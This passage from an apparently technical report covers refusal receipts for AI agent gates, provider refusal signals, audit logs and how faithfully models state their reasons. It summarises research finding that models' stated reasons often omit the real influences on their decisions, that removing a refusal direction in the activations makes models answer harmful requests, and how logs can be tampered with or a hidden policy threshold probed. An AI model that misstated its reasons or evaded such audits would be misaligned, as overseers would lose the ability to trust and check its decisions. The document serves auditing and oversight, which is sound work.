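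Like Zhu and Wang's gate, which can return Indeterminate, this gate distinguishes a violated requirement from one whose status is unknown. When evidence is missing or conflicting, it normally defers the action and requests the evidence it needs. The code `approval_missing` doesn't make this distinction, because it could mean either that the approval system has no approval on file or that the system didn't respond. The agent should ask the manager in the first case and wait in the second, so each needs its own code.

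"Unknown" can also result from a limit in the software. When a requirement has up to twelve usable pieces of evidence, the prototype examines every combination of them. With more than twelve, it returns "unknown", even if the evidence would have settled the question.

### Sound reasons from false facts

Suppose a clerk meant to add supplier S-17 to list 12 but typed S-71. The gate then denies order 4 with `supplier_not_listed`. That reason is correct, because the gate evaluated B and S-17 was not on the list. But the agent's order has no error to fix, so someone needs to correct the list instead.

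Signed evidence can still be false. In He and Yu's admission design, authentic evidence has a known origin and hasn't been altered, but it may have come from a genuine sensor that gave a wrong reading. Sources that agree can also all be wrong, since they may share a fault. Alglave and Cousot prove only what follows from a set of facts, and they leave the correctness of those facts to whoever deploys their software.

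The agent can limit the damage by wording its reason carefully. If it says "S-17 is not on supplier list 12" instead of "the company has not approved S-17", its statement is true despite the clerk's mistake, and the user knows which record to question. An auditor who wants to check whether the company approved S-17 needs a source other than the list, such as the purchasing department's original approval of the supplier.

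### When no rule matched

The purchasing gate allows any order that no constraint forbids, whereas some other gates deny any action that no rule permits. Suppose the operator switches the purchasing gate to deny by default and adds permissions for stationery and furniture. The agent then tries to buy a software licence for €90 from a listed supplier. A doesn't apply, B is met and the user has lifted C, but neither permission covers software. The gate denies the order because no rule permits it, so there is no prohibition to report as the reason.

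The correct reason is that no permission matched. Citing the furniture rule would be misleading because it doesn't cover software. The receipt should also distinguish this denial from one under an explicit prohibition, because the operator may have forgotten about software licences. If the log contains many such denials, the operator could use them to find gaps in the policy.

A default denial takes more work to verify than a cited prohibition, which the auditor can check with that one rule and the facts it concerns. A receipt reporting that no permission matched is false if even one did, so the auditor needs every permission in the policy version that the gate applied. For a finite set of simple rules, a program can check them all. In more powerful rule systems, where rules can keep producing new conclusions, a proof can show that a claim follows but, as Alglave and Cousot note, can't in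 general show that no derivation exists.

The repair also works differently. Suppose that one permission covers furniture up to €600 and another covers any order with a director's signature. Chairs for €620 without a signature match neither, and the gate denies the order because both permissions fail:

`deny = (furniture permission fails) and (director permission fails)`

The agent needs to satisfy only one of the permissions. It could find chairs that cost €20 less, or it could ask the director. If the receipt listed both unmet conditions as requirements, the agent might do both unnecessarily, so the receipt should present them as alternatives. With order 2, the agent has to deal with every item. A plain list of codes is therefore ambiguous unless the format states whether the agent must deal with all of them or any one.

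### Reasons that guide a repair

In Liu and colleagues' design, an agent receives a Reject Receipt when a mobile network refuses its proposal. The receipt contains the reason for the refusal and instructions for repair. Each reason code corresponds to the smallest change by the agent that could make its next attempt acceptable. If a number was out of range, the receipt includes the acceptable range. An empty range means the agent can't succeed by changing that number alone.

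The receipt also limits pointless retries. The software evaluates a new attempt only if the agent has made progress, and it recognises five kinds:

- The set of violated conditions has become smaller.
- The agent has repaired a required field that the receipt named.
- A number has moved into the acceptable range.
- The relevant network configuration has changed.
- The scheduled time for a retry has arrived, and the reservation that blocked the action has changed.

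After two attempts in a row without progress, the software refers the matter to a person.

The test for a smaller set works best with complete lists of violations. If the purchasing gate reports only `approval_missing` and then, after the agent obtains approval, only `supplier_not_listed`, the second set is no smaller than the first, even though the agent has resolved one violation. Liu and colleagues' published procedure for the initial checks returns at the first failure. Unless the software keeps checking to fill in the receipt, the set will often contain only one item, and the agent will have to show progress in another way.

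Scripted programs tested the receipts by resubmitting refused actions, using 720 original requests in each of three groups. In the first group, every request could succeed with a suitable change. A program that resent the same action never succeeded within the test's limit of 24 submissions. A program that read the receipts succeeded every time, with at most three evaluations per request. In the second group, the requests were impossible at first and became possible later. Both programs succeeded every time, but resending took up to 16 evaluations per request, while reading the receipts took at most two.

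The third group contained requests that could never succeed. The program that read the receipts kept retrying half of them until it reached the limit, so a correct reason for a refusal isn't enough to make an agent stop. When the researchers added the progress test and a limit on retries, every request ended after at most two evaluations, in either a final rejection or a referral to a person.

These results show that the receipts contain enough information for a program written to use them, but not how well language models would use it. The comparison also favours the receipts in the first group, where an unchanged action could not succeed. Reasons helped much less in the LEANGUARD tests, which used actual models.

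The smallest repair can also defeat the purpose of a rule. Instruction A requires approval for orders over €500, so an agent could avoid it by splitting the €620 order into two orders of €310. The operator presumably wanted a manager to see purchases of that size, so it would be better for the receipt to suggest getting approval and for the rule to add up related orders. Repair advice should also state who can make each change. The agent can choose another supplier, but only the manager can approve the order and only the user can lift C.

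### What a reason reveals

An agent can pass on the reason for a refusal to its user, and possibly to anyone else who can influence the agent. The operator may not want all of these people to know its rules. Suppose the operator keeps the €500 threshold secret so that people don't place orders just below it. If the gate lists every failed constraint, somebody can find the threshold without buying anything. They name an unlisted supplier in every order, so the gate always refuses, and they vary only the amount. Whenever `approval_missing` appears in the list, the amount is over the threshold. If they halve the remaining range each time, they need at most 20 refused orders to find the threshold among the million possible amounts up to €10,000.

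These attempts would reveal nothing about the threshold if the gate returned only "denied", or if it checked the supplier first and stopped there. A complete report therefore helps both an honest user and someone probing the policy, and a designer can't limit that help to the honest user unless the gate can tell them apart. A limit on refused attempts slows the probing, but an honest agent with a difficult order may reach the limit too.

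Reasons can also reveal facts about other people. Suppose the operator suspends a supplier during a fraud investigation. The code `supplier_under_investigation` would be sound and useful to an auditor. But an agent exchanging messages with the supplier might repeat it, and the supplier could then destroy evidence. The disclosure could also harm a supplier that turned out to be innocent.

aiAuthZ sends the same string to the agent and the audit log, but the two could receive different codes. The gate could record the investigation in the log and send the agent `supplier_not_accepted`, a broader code that it also uses for unlisted suppliers. The agent would then know to find another supplier, which is all it needs to know for the repair. A false code, such as `budget_exceeded`, would also hide the investigation, but the agent would waste time looking for cheaper goods from a supplier it can't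 use.

If the gate returns `reason_withheld` only during investigations, anyone who learns this can infer from the code that an investigation is under way. If the gate instead omits the sensitive code and reports only the other failures, the codes it reports are still correct, but the agent will fix those failures and then get another refusal it can't explain. A broad code that also covers many ordinary cases avoids both problems, but it makes the advice less precise.

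The case for giving full reasons seems stronger for most purchasing rules. Employees can often read the approval threshold in the company handbook, so hiding it from their agent would protect little and cause repeated refusals. Details of an investigation are different, because their disclosure can't be undone and the agent doesn't need them. Where the law entitles a person to accurate reasons for a decision, the operator may also be less free to replace a specific reason with a broad one.

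## Refusals made inside the model

A gate can report why it refused because it runs named checks and can copy their results into a receipt. A language model that refuses has no such results to copy. Suppose the operator runs the purchasing agent without a gate, so A, B and C exist only as text in the model's context. On Monday afternoon the user asks for €620 of desk chairs from a listed supplier, and no manager has approved the order. The model replies, "I can't place this order because purchases are forbidden at the moment," and proposes no tool call.

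The model produced that sentence one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it used everything in its context to compute how likely every possible next token was, and the software picked one. This procedure doesn't produce a labelled value, such as "C: failed", that the harness could copy into a log. The model produced the words "I can't place this order" first, then generated the reason by the same process.

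An auditor can check only part of what a sound reason requires. The condition the model named did fail, since C was in force on Monday and forbids the order. But the auditor can't tell whether the model evaluated C. The model may have declined because of A, both A and C, or training that made it cautious about spending money, and it could have written the same sentence in each case.

Many refusals come with no reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, covers several models' replies to requests they mostly declined. GPT-4o gave no rationale in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92%. Training can account for such differences. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on refusals that contained only a statement of refusal, only a rationale, or both. Developers can therefore vary the two parts separately, and a rationale in a reply partly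 reflects the examples the model learned from.

### Blocks by a separate classifier

Some refusals that seem to come from the model actually come from a classifier, a separate program that scores text for signs of prohibited content. In this report, a classifier that can stop a reply is a gate, and its blocks are gate denials. The agent's operator usually doesn't run this gate and learns of its decisions only through the model provider's response.

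According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, the response contains `stop_reason: "refusal"`, a category and a short explanation. There are five categories: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with developing competing models), `reasoning_extraction` (asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning) and `general_harms`. If a refusal fits none of them, the category and explanation are both empty. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of the categories, but gives no such warning for `reasoning_extraction`. The caller can therefore learn from the category which policy area triggered the classifier, but not whether the request was harmful. The response doesn't include a score, rule or classifier version, or identify the passage that triggered the refusal.

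The stop reason is easy to misread. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* ties it to classifiers that intervene while the model is writing, but the documentation for Anthropic's agent software describes it as a way to detect when the model declines. A refusal that the model writes as ordinary text may arrive without this stop reason. A response with this stop reason also counts as a success at the network level, so software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal.

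An operator can have Anthropic's API pass a blocked request to another model. The response then names the model that answered, and a marker identifies the model that declined and the refusal category. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those turns contain no marker because no model declined them, but the list of attempts still identifies the fallback. If the harness saves only the text of the replies, an auditor will see no refusal and assume that one model wrote everything. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described a similar arrangement, in which monitors rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

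According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a separate `refusal` field in the API's response indicates that the model declined, and the response includes any explanation the model generated. The field helps an operator count refusals, but the explanation is only the model's text. When a filter removes content, the API instead reports `content_filter` as the reason generation stopped.

OpenAI's error code `cyber_policy` is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives two possible causes. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, a classifier may have flagged the current request. Or earlier traffic may have crossed a threshold and led OpenAI to withdraw access temporarily. Even a harmless request then gets the same code, and if the organisation doesn't send a separate identifier for each user, one person's requests can block everyone. OpenAI also runs slower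 checks on some requests and may then withhold the reply. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* cautions that a notice of such a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

Google's response comes closest to a receipt that an auditor could check. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked reply has the finish reason `SAFETY` and scores for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In one example, dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 and is marked `blocked`, while hate speech has a score of 0.11 and isn't marked. An auditor who knows the thresholds, which the caller chooses, can check that the block follows from the scores, but not that the scores are right. Google doesn't change these filters for a model version it has already released, so the model version also identifies the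 filter. However, the filters are off by default for recent models and return no scores when off, and some blocks carry only the code `OTHER`.

Google's filter also gives the model no feedback about a block, so if the user asks why a reply is missing, any explanation the model offers is a guess.

| Signal in the response | What it tells the caller | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: `stop_reason: "refusal"` | A classifier intervened, often with a policy area | Gate denial by the provider |
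| OpenAI: `refusal` field | The model declined, perhaps with an explanation | Model refusal |
| OpenAI: `content_filter` | A filter removed content | Gate denial by the provider |
| OpenAI: `cyber_policy` | A flagged request or suspended access | Gate denial, trigger unknown |
| Google: `SAFETY` | A filter blocked the reply, with scores | Gate denial by the provider |
| Google: `OTHER` | Generation stopped or the prompt was blocked for another reason | Cannot be determined |

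### Experiments on stated reasons

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's decision, so they introduce a known one. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, acknowledged the hint. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed rationale was not a sign of honesty.

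Young repeated the design with 12 open models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Overall, they acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. These rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

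It also matters a lot whether the harness takes the reason from the chain of thought or the final answer. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a receipt that copies its reason from the final answer will often omit an influence that the chain of thought mentions.

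*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints, though less often in models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models aren't necessarily easier to check.

None of these rates applies directly to refusals. A model arguably shouldn't use a hint, while an agent that refuses because of C is doing what the user asked and has no obvious reason to hide it. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones. The rate for instructions could be higher or lower than the rate for hints, and somebody would have to measure it.

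*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) studied refusals more directly by comparing models' stated policies with their behaviour. Mittal asked four models what they would refuse in each of 45 categories of harm. A judge model sorted the answers into absolute rules, rules with exceptions, and answers too vague to test. Mittal then sent the models requests in fresh conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched the stated rule. Llama-3.3-70B's stated policy was to refuse everything in 36 categories, but its behaviour matched that policy only 21% of the time. o4-mini's behaviour matched its testable rules 80% of the time, although its policy was too vague to test in 13 categories.

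Part of this gap comes from requests that the models may not have recognised. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful requests in their original form and 23% after changes to their wording or language. The judging is also flawed, because the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, is one of the four models under test, although Mittal describes it as external to them. Even so, the gaps are large enough that a reply such as "my policy forbids all requests of this kind" is weak evidence that the model applies any such rule.

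A stated policy is too general for a receipt, which must give the reason for one decision. Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Small open models chose between several films or people, each with a short profile, and then named an option they had ruled out and the fact missing from its profile. For example, Llama-3.1-8B said it had rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead didn't change the model's original choice.

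Most of the evidence was less clear than that example. In one group of three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 and a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The same comparison wasn't statistically significant with a second group of models, or when the first group had six options instead of four. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected option's profile than when it went to an option the model hadn't mentioned. Merely editing the text near a stated reason can therefore change a decision, and without an irrelevant edit for comparison, researchers would attribute that effect to the reason.

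About 32% of the specific reasons were also false judging by the profile alone, because it contained the fact that the model called missing. An auditor can catch errors like these in an agent's refusals without running an experiment. For example, if the model had cited C on Tuesday afternoon, after the user lifted it, the auditor could see from the instruction history that the reason was wrong.

### Measurements inside the model

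Researchers with access to a model's internals can study its refusals without relying on its text. At each layer, the model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages, which defines a direction in the space of activations. Models answered harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction and refused harmless ones when they added it.

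Later work complicated this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cone of directions that produce refusals, and investigates whether they work through independent mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their similarity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, which makes it less likely that an auditor could use the directions to tell apart the reasons for refusing. The analysis found that the directions share a core for refusing, and that the parts specific to each category shape the style of the refusal.

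*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied refusals in which a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. One intervention on the activations made Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B begin every reply like a refusal, but on Qwen3 only about a third of those replies went on to refuse. The rest went back to answering the question. When the researchers broke the direction used in the intervention into components, they found refusal openings, apologies, official-sounding language and hedging. These components concern how a refusal sounds, so an auditor would learn little from them about its cause.

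Internal measurements can sometimes show roughly where a refusal failed. According to *Minionese* (2026), a reliable refusal requires the model's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and to point far enough along the refusal direction. The three models it examines didn't meet the first condition for languages in the benchmark's fourth tier. An engineer could use this distinction to check whether a model answered a harmful request because it didn't detect the harm or despite detecting it.

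None of these methods can give the reason for a particular refusal. During Monday's refusal, an engineer could measure how far the activations pointed along the refusal direction, and a high value would confirm a tendency to refuse. It wouldn't show whether A or C was the reason, because the direction summarises many requests and doesn't correspond to either instruction. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find an internal signal for each instruction, show that changing the signal changes the decision, and measure how often the signal is wrong. Most operators couldn't use such signals, because they reach the model through an API that doesn't return activations. OpenAI can return the log probability of each token in a refusal, but that measures how likely the wording was.

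### Removing the instruction or leaving it alone

An operator without access to the internals can still experiment on the context. Two tests are useful, and they answer different questions:

- The removal test takes the cited instruction out and leaves everything else. If refusals become much rarer, the instruction was needed in that context.
- The sole-instruction test takes out every other instruction that could explain the refusal. If refusals remain common, and are rare when the cited instruction goes too, that instruction is enough to produce them.

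Suppose the operator saved the full context of Monday's refusal and runs it 200 times with C and 200 times without it. The model refuses in 180 runs with C and 170 runs without C, or 90% and 85%. The difference is 5 percentage points. For two proportions *p₁* and *p₂* from *n₁* and *n₂* runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

```
(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

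0.05 ± 1.96 × √( 0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200 )
0.05 ± 0.065
```

The interval is about −1.5 to 11.5 points. It includes zero, so the runs don't establish that C had any effect, but they also don't rule out an effect of 10 points. If the true difference is 5 points at these rates, the operator would need nearly 700 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignores C. The order also lacks the approval that A requires, and A is still in the context when the operator removes C. As with the overdetermined denial of order 2, either instruction may be enough. The sole-instruction test can reveal this. Suppose that the operator also runs the context 200 times with C but not A, and 200 times with neither:

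| Instructions about this order | Refusals in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| A and C | 180 |
| A only | 170 |
| C only | 176 |
| Neither | 6 |

Adding C alone raises the number of refusals from 6 to 176, an increase of 85 points (interval about 80 to 90). When A is already present, C adds only 5 points. Removing A from the full context has an even smaller effect, lowering refusals from 180 to 176. But when both are absent, the model almost always goes ahead. An operator who ran only removal tests might conclude that each instruction is useless and delete both from a later version, and the agent would then start buying chairs without approval during a ban.

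The last row of the table also shows how often the model refuses with neither instruction. If it had refused 170 times, its training or something else in the context would be enough to cause refusals, and the operator couldn't attribute the refusals in the row above to C. This is likely with dangerous requests, which a model may decline whatever the operator's instructions are. The operator can't remove the model's training to test its effect, as it can with an instruction.

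The sole-instruction test can also mislead. It shows that C can produce a refusal by itself, but the model might still rely on A when both are present. Some instructions also work only in combination. If one requires approval for unusual orders and another defines orders over €500 as unusual, each may fail to cause a refusal alone, and the removal test will work better. Testing every combination is impractical because 20 instructions have over a million combinations, so the operator has to choose the ones that could plausibly explain the refusal.

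The operator should run the test both with C deleted and with C replaced by an irrelevant instruction of similar length, since Rastogi found that an irrelevant edit can change a decision. The runs need a simulated purchasing system so that they don't place real orders for chairs. The operator should count classifier blocks separately and check which model answered each time, because a fallback partway through would mix two models in one count. The operator should also check the software that counts refusals against a sample of the replies. An early version of Rastogi's software mistook the option a model had just rejected for its choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be judged.

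Even a clear result shows only how the model tends to behave in this context, so it can't establish for certain why the model refused on Monday. If the model refused in 180 runs with C and 10 without it, C very probably made the difference on Monday, but a few such refusals would have happened anyway. A model that always gives the same output for the same input would allow a direct comparison of one run with and without C. The models Rastogi ran locally gave the original choice in all 1,264 unedited repetitions. Mittal used commercial APIs and took the majority of three responses, because the outputs varied slightly even at the setting meant to prevent that.

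### Wording for the receipt

When a model refuses without a gate, the harness has to write the record. For Monday's refusal it might read:

```
receipt        m-207
written        Monday 14:30:05, by harness H1
request        user U: desk chairs, €620, supplier S-17
event          model refusal, no tool call proposed
gate           none
model          name and version returned by the provider
context        stored copy ctx-207, with its hash
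instructions   A  in force, forbids the order without approval
               B  in force, met
               C  in force, forbids the order
model's text   "purchases are forbidden at the moment"
cause          not established
```

The harness takes the status of A, B and C from the list of instructions and keeps the model's words in a separate field. It shouldn't convert those words into the code `purchases_forbidden`, which G1 uses after evaluating C. A code such as `model_cited:C` avoids confusion with G1's result. The stored context allows someone to run the tests later.

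The summary that people read needs the same care. These sentences claim no more than the evidence supports:

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A reply that gives a reason | "The model declined. Its reply cited instruction C, which was in force." |
| A reply without a reason | "The model declined and gave no reason." |
| A classifier block with a category | "The provider reported a classifier block in the category `cyber`." |
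| The error `cyber_policy` | "The provider blocked the request under `cyber_policy`. The trigger may have been this request or earlier traffic." |
| The removal test | "In 200 reruns each, the model refused 180 times with C and 170 times without it." |
| All four versions of the context | "In reruns, A and C were each enough to make the model refuse in most cases." |

The last two sentences belong in a later record that refers to m-207, because nobody had those results when the model refused.

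## Detecting altered, missing and unrecorded decisions

A receipt that was accurate when the gate wrote it can still mislead an auditor later if someone has edited it or deleted the receipts around it. Other decisions never reach the log. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the gate wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every event that should be there. Most established techniques protect only integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for protecting agents' logs, lists completeness as a non-goal because it can protect only the events that reach it.

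### A chain of four receipts

On Tuesday evening the purchasing agent's log contains four receipts. The first three, r-101 to r-103, record the denials of orders 1, 2 and 3, and r-104 records that the gate allowed order 4. In a hash chain, the gate stores a hash with each entry and computes it from the entry, its position and the previous hash:

```
h1 = H(start, 1, r-101)
h2 = H(h1,    2, r-102)
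h3 = H(h2,    3, r-103)
h4 = H(h3,    4, r-104)
```

An auditor checks the log by recomputing every hash. Suppose someone changes the supplier in r-102 to hide that the agent tried to use an unlisted one on Monday. The recomputed h2 no longer matches the stored one. If they replace h2 as well, h3 no longer matches, because it depends on the old h2. Deleting r-102 leaves a gap between positions 1 and 3, and h3 then depends on a hash that no remaining entry has. *aiAuthZ* uses this kind of chain, and its checking tool reports whether the first fault is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or an entry that doesn't match its own hash.

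If someone deletes r-104, the last entry, the other three still form a valid chain, with no sign that there was a fourth. The chain also still verifies if someone edits r-102 and then recomputes all the later hashes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logging AI-assisted work, has this limit and leaves the remedy to future work. If the gate crashes before it writes a receipt for a fifth order, the chain still verifies, with no record of that order.

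A chain also protects only the data that goes into the hashes. Dai and colleagues built one that leaves out the time of each entry, so changing a time wouldn't break it, although their database doesn't let the log's writers change anything. aiAuthZ deliberately hashes a digest of each payload instead of the encrypted payload itself, so the operator can erase old payloads without breaking the chain. The software marks those rows as redacted and adds an entry for the erasure.

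### Signatures and the holder of the key

If the gate signs each entry together with its hash, an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the gate's secret key can't produce a valid replacement for r-102. The operator usually does have the key, and can change r-102, recompute the chain and sign everything again. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the key signed these entries, which may not be the originals. Frequent key changes give some protection against intruders who do get the key. If the gate destroys Monday's key on Monday night, someone who breaks in on Tuesday can't re-sign Monday's entries, but an operator who kept a copy of the key still can.

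Signatures also don't reveal that the end of a log has been cut off, because the signature on r-103 remains valid after r-104 is gone. In the invented case of the firm whose agent emails documents, Zhao includes a chained, signed log that passes every check. It records three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it doesn't log, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the same account, and the signatures are valid in all three cases.

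### Transparency logs

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes differently. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

```
a  = H(r-101)   b = H(r-102)   c  = H(r-103)   d = H(r-104)
ab = H(a, b)                   cd = H(c, d)
root = H(ab, cd)
```

To prove that r-102 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor r-102, *a* and *cd*. The auditor computes *b*, then *ab*, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. The other three receipts stay private. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

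The auditor can also use the tree to verify that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root on Monday evening, when the log had two entries and the root was *ab*. On Tuesday evening the operator supplies *cd*, and the auditor combines it with the saved *ab*. If the result is Tuesday's root, the first two entries are unchanged. If someone had altered r-102 overnight, the operator couldn't in practice find a value that combined with *ab* to give Tuesday's root.

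An operator who keeps the tree and all its roots can rebuild them as easily as a chain. A transparency log therefore involves a separate party, which runs the tree, publishes the roots and supplies proofs to anyone who asks. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes of agents' records outside the organisation, on a blockchain, for the same reason. An append-only log that the operator runs may expose some tampering, but the auditor still has to trust the operator.

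Once the gate has registered its four receipts, any edit, deletion or rewrite contradicts a root that someone else holds. But the party that runs the log could show the operator and the auditor different trees. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, suggests that auditors compare the roots they receive, operators register entries with several services, or someone publish the roots in a public ledger.

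### Outside checkpoints

A simpler arrangement needs only an outside party who regularly stores two values, the number of log entries and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes this for an open-source package by Brian Kuan that keeps hash-chained logs of agents' actions. Kuan plans to fund the work by charging to store these values, but hash chains would need an outside party regardless, because of how they work.

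Suppose the company's external accountant stores "2 entries, h2" on Monday at 18:00 and "4 entries, h4" on Tuesday at 18:00. If the log later ends at r-103, it has fewer than the four entries the accountant recorded. If the operator alters r-102 and recomputes and re-signs the whole chain, the latest hash will no longer be h4.

This protection starts only when the accountant stores the values. The gate denied order 2 on Monday at 14:00. If an operator had rewritten r-102 at 17:00, the accountant would have stored the false version's hash an hour later. Hourly checkpoints would limit the time for such changes to an hour.

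A trusted timestamp, usually issued under RFC 3161, is weaker than a checkpoint. A timestamp service signs a hash together with the time, which proves that h4 existed by Tuesday at 18:00. But an operator who removes r-104 can present h3 with an earlier timestamp and claim that nothing happened afterwards. The operator could also obtain timestamps for two versions of the log and choose between them later. The auditor needs either a fixed schedule of timestamps or a witness that records the sequence.

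The table shows which changes each technique reveals. "Edit" and "deletion" mean that someone changes or removes an entry without recomputing the later hashes.

| Technique | Edit | Deletion from the middle | Cut-off tail | Rewritten chain | Event never written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hash chain with signatures | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the forger lacks the key | No |
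| Transparency log run by another party | Yes | Yes | Yes, for registered entries | Yes, for registered entries | No |
| Outside checkpoint of a chain | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the checkpoint | Yes, up to the checkpoint | No |

Gaps in numbering can reveal some unwritten events if a component numbers each event before it reaches the log. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, places observers at five points, including model calls and tool calls, and each observer numbers what passes through its channel. If the log has tool calls 41 and 43 but not 42, a call is missing. If a gate assigns a number only as it writes the receipt, a decision that it fails to write leaves no gap. A call through a channel without an observer leaves no gap either.

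### One outcome for every attempt

Kamimura's draft, revised in October 2026, applies a similar idea to refusals. It is an individual Internet-Draft from the VeritasChain Standards Organization, and it builds on SCITT, an IETF architecture for registering signed statements with an outside transparency service. When someone asks an AI system to generate content, the system creates a record called ATTEMPT before any safety evaluation begins. Afterwards it creates exactly one outcome, which refers to that attempt:

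- DENY: the system refused the request.
- GENERATE: it produced the content.
- ERROR: it failed for a technical reason.

The system records each request before evaluating it, so a missing outcome is visible. If it recorded requests only after evaluating them, it could omit embarrassing ones and no one could tell from the record.

The draft covers only content generation and refers readers elsewhere for the actions of agents. Applying its rule to tool calls takes some changes that are not in the draft:

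- The harness registers an ATTEMPT for each proposed call before the gate evaluates it, with a hash of the tool's name and arguments in place of the prompt.
- ALLOW replaces GENERATE. It records only the gate's decision, so a further record has to show whether the executor acted.
- A hold is not an outcome, and the attempt stays open until a person decides.
- A retry counts as a new attempt.

Suppose that the purchasing agent's log for a year contains 1,000 attempts, of which the gate allowed 940 and denied 52, while 5 ended in errors:

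```
1,000 − (940 + 52 + 5) = 3
```

Three attempts have no recorded outcome. They may be waiting for a manager, the gate may have crashed, or someone may have withheld the results. The auditor can look up the three identifiers and ask about each. If the other records are correct, the true number of denials is between 52 and 55. The three attempts are only 0.3% of all attempts, but if all three were denied, they would be more than 5% of the denials.

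Equal totals wouldn't prove that every attempt has an outcome. These four orders have four recorded outcomes:

| Attempt | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | DENY |
| Order 2 | DENY and ALLOW |
| Order 3 | None |
| Order 4 | ALLOW |

Order 2 might have two outcomes because the harness reused its identifier for a retry. In the larger log, a fault that wrote three denials twice would raise denials to 55 and make the totals balance, although three attempts would still have no outcome. Software therefore has to match each outcome to its attempt, as Kamimura's rule requires by allowing at most one outcome per attempt. Under the draft, an outcome without an attempt indicates a fabricated record or a logging failure.

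Matching attempts to outcomes can't reveal the removal of a whole pair. If someone deletes both the ATTEMPT and the DENY for one refused order, the log has 999 attempts and 996 outcomes, and the same three attempts are still without outcomes. Kamimura points out that detecting this requires a commitment to the full set of records. An outside checkpoint would be enough, because it would show 1,997 records where the log now has 1,995.

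The count is useful even to an auditor who has the root of a Merkle tree. Some designs repeat the last entry when the number of entries is odd, so the three receipts r-101, r-102 and r-103 give the same root as four receipts with r-103 twice. A related draft, *CPP Core* (Kamimura, 2026), documents the limits of this practice and requires verifiers to compare the tree's size with a sealed count of events.

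The protection also depends on when the ATTEMPT leaves the operator's control. The system has to create it before the evaluation but may register it later. The refusal draft suggests registering daily for basic use and within seconds for the strictest use. With daily registration, an operator could look through the day's results and discard unwelcome pairs before the transparency service received them. To prevent this, the harness would have to wait for proof of registration before passing a call to the gate, which would delay every call.

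Kamimura acknowledges that the draft can't detect a system that bypasses logging entirely, or an operator who colludes with the transparency service. The October revision replaced an earlier claim that registering attempts first "prevents" selective logging with the weaker claim that it makes some omissions detectable. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, another draft that requires attempts to be registered first, guarantees "no selective logging" in its abstract, but such a rule can't provide that guarantee.

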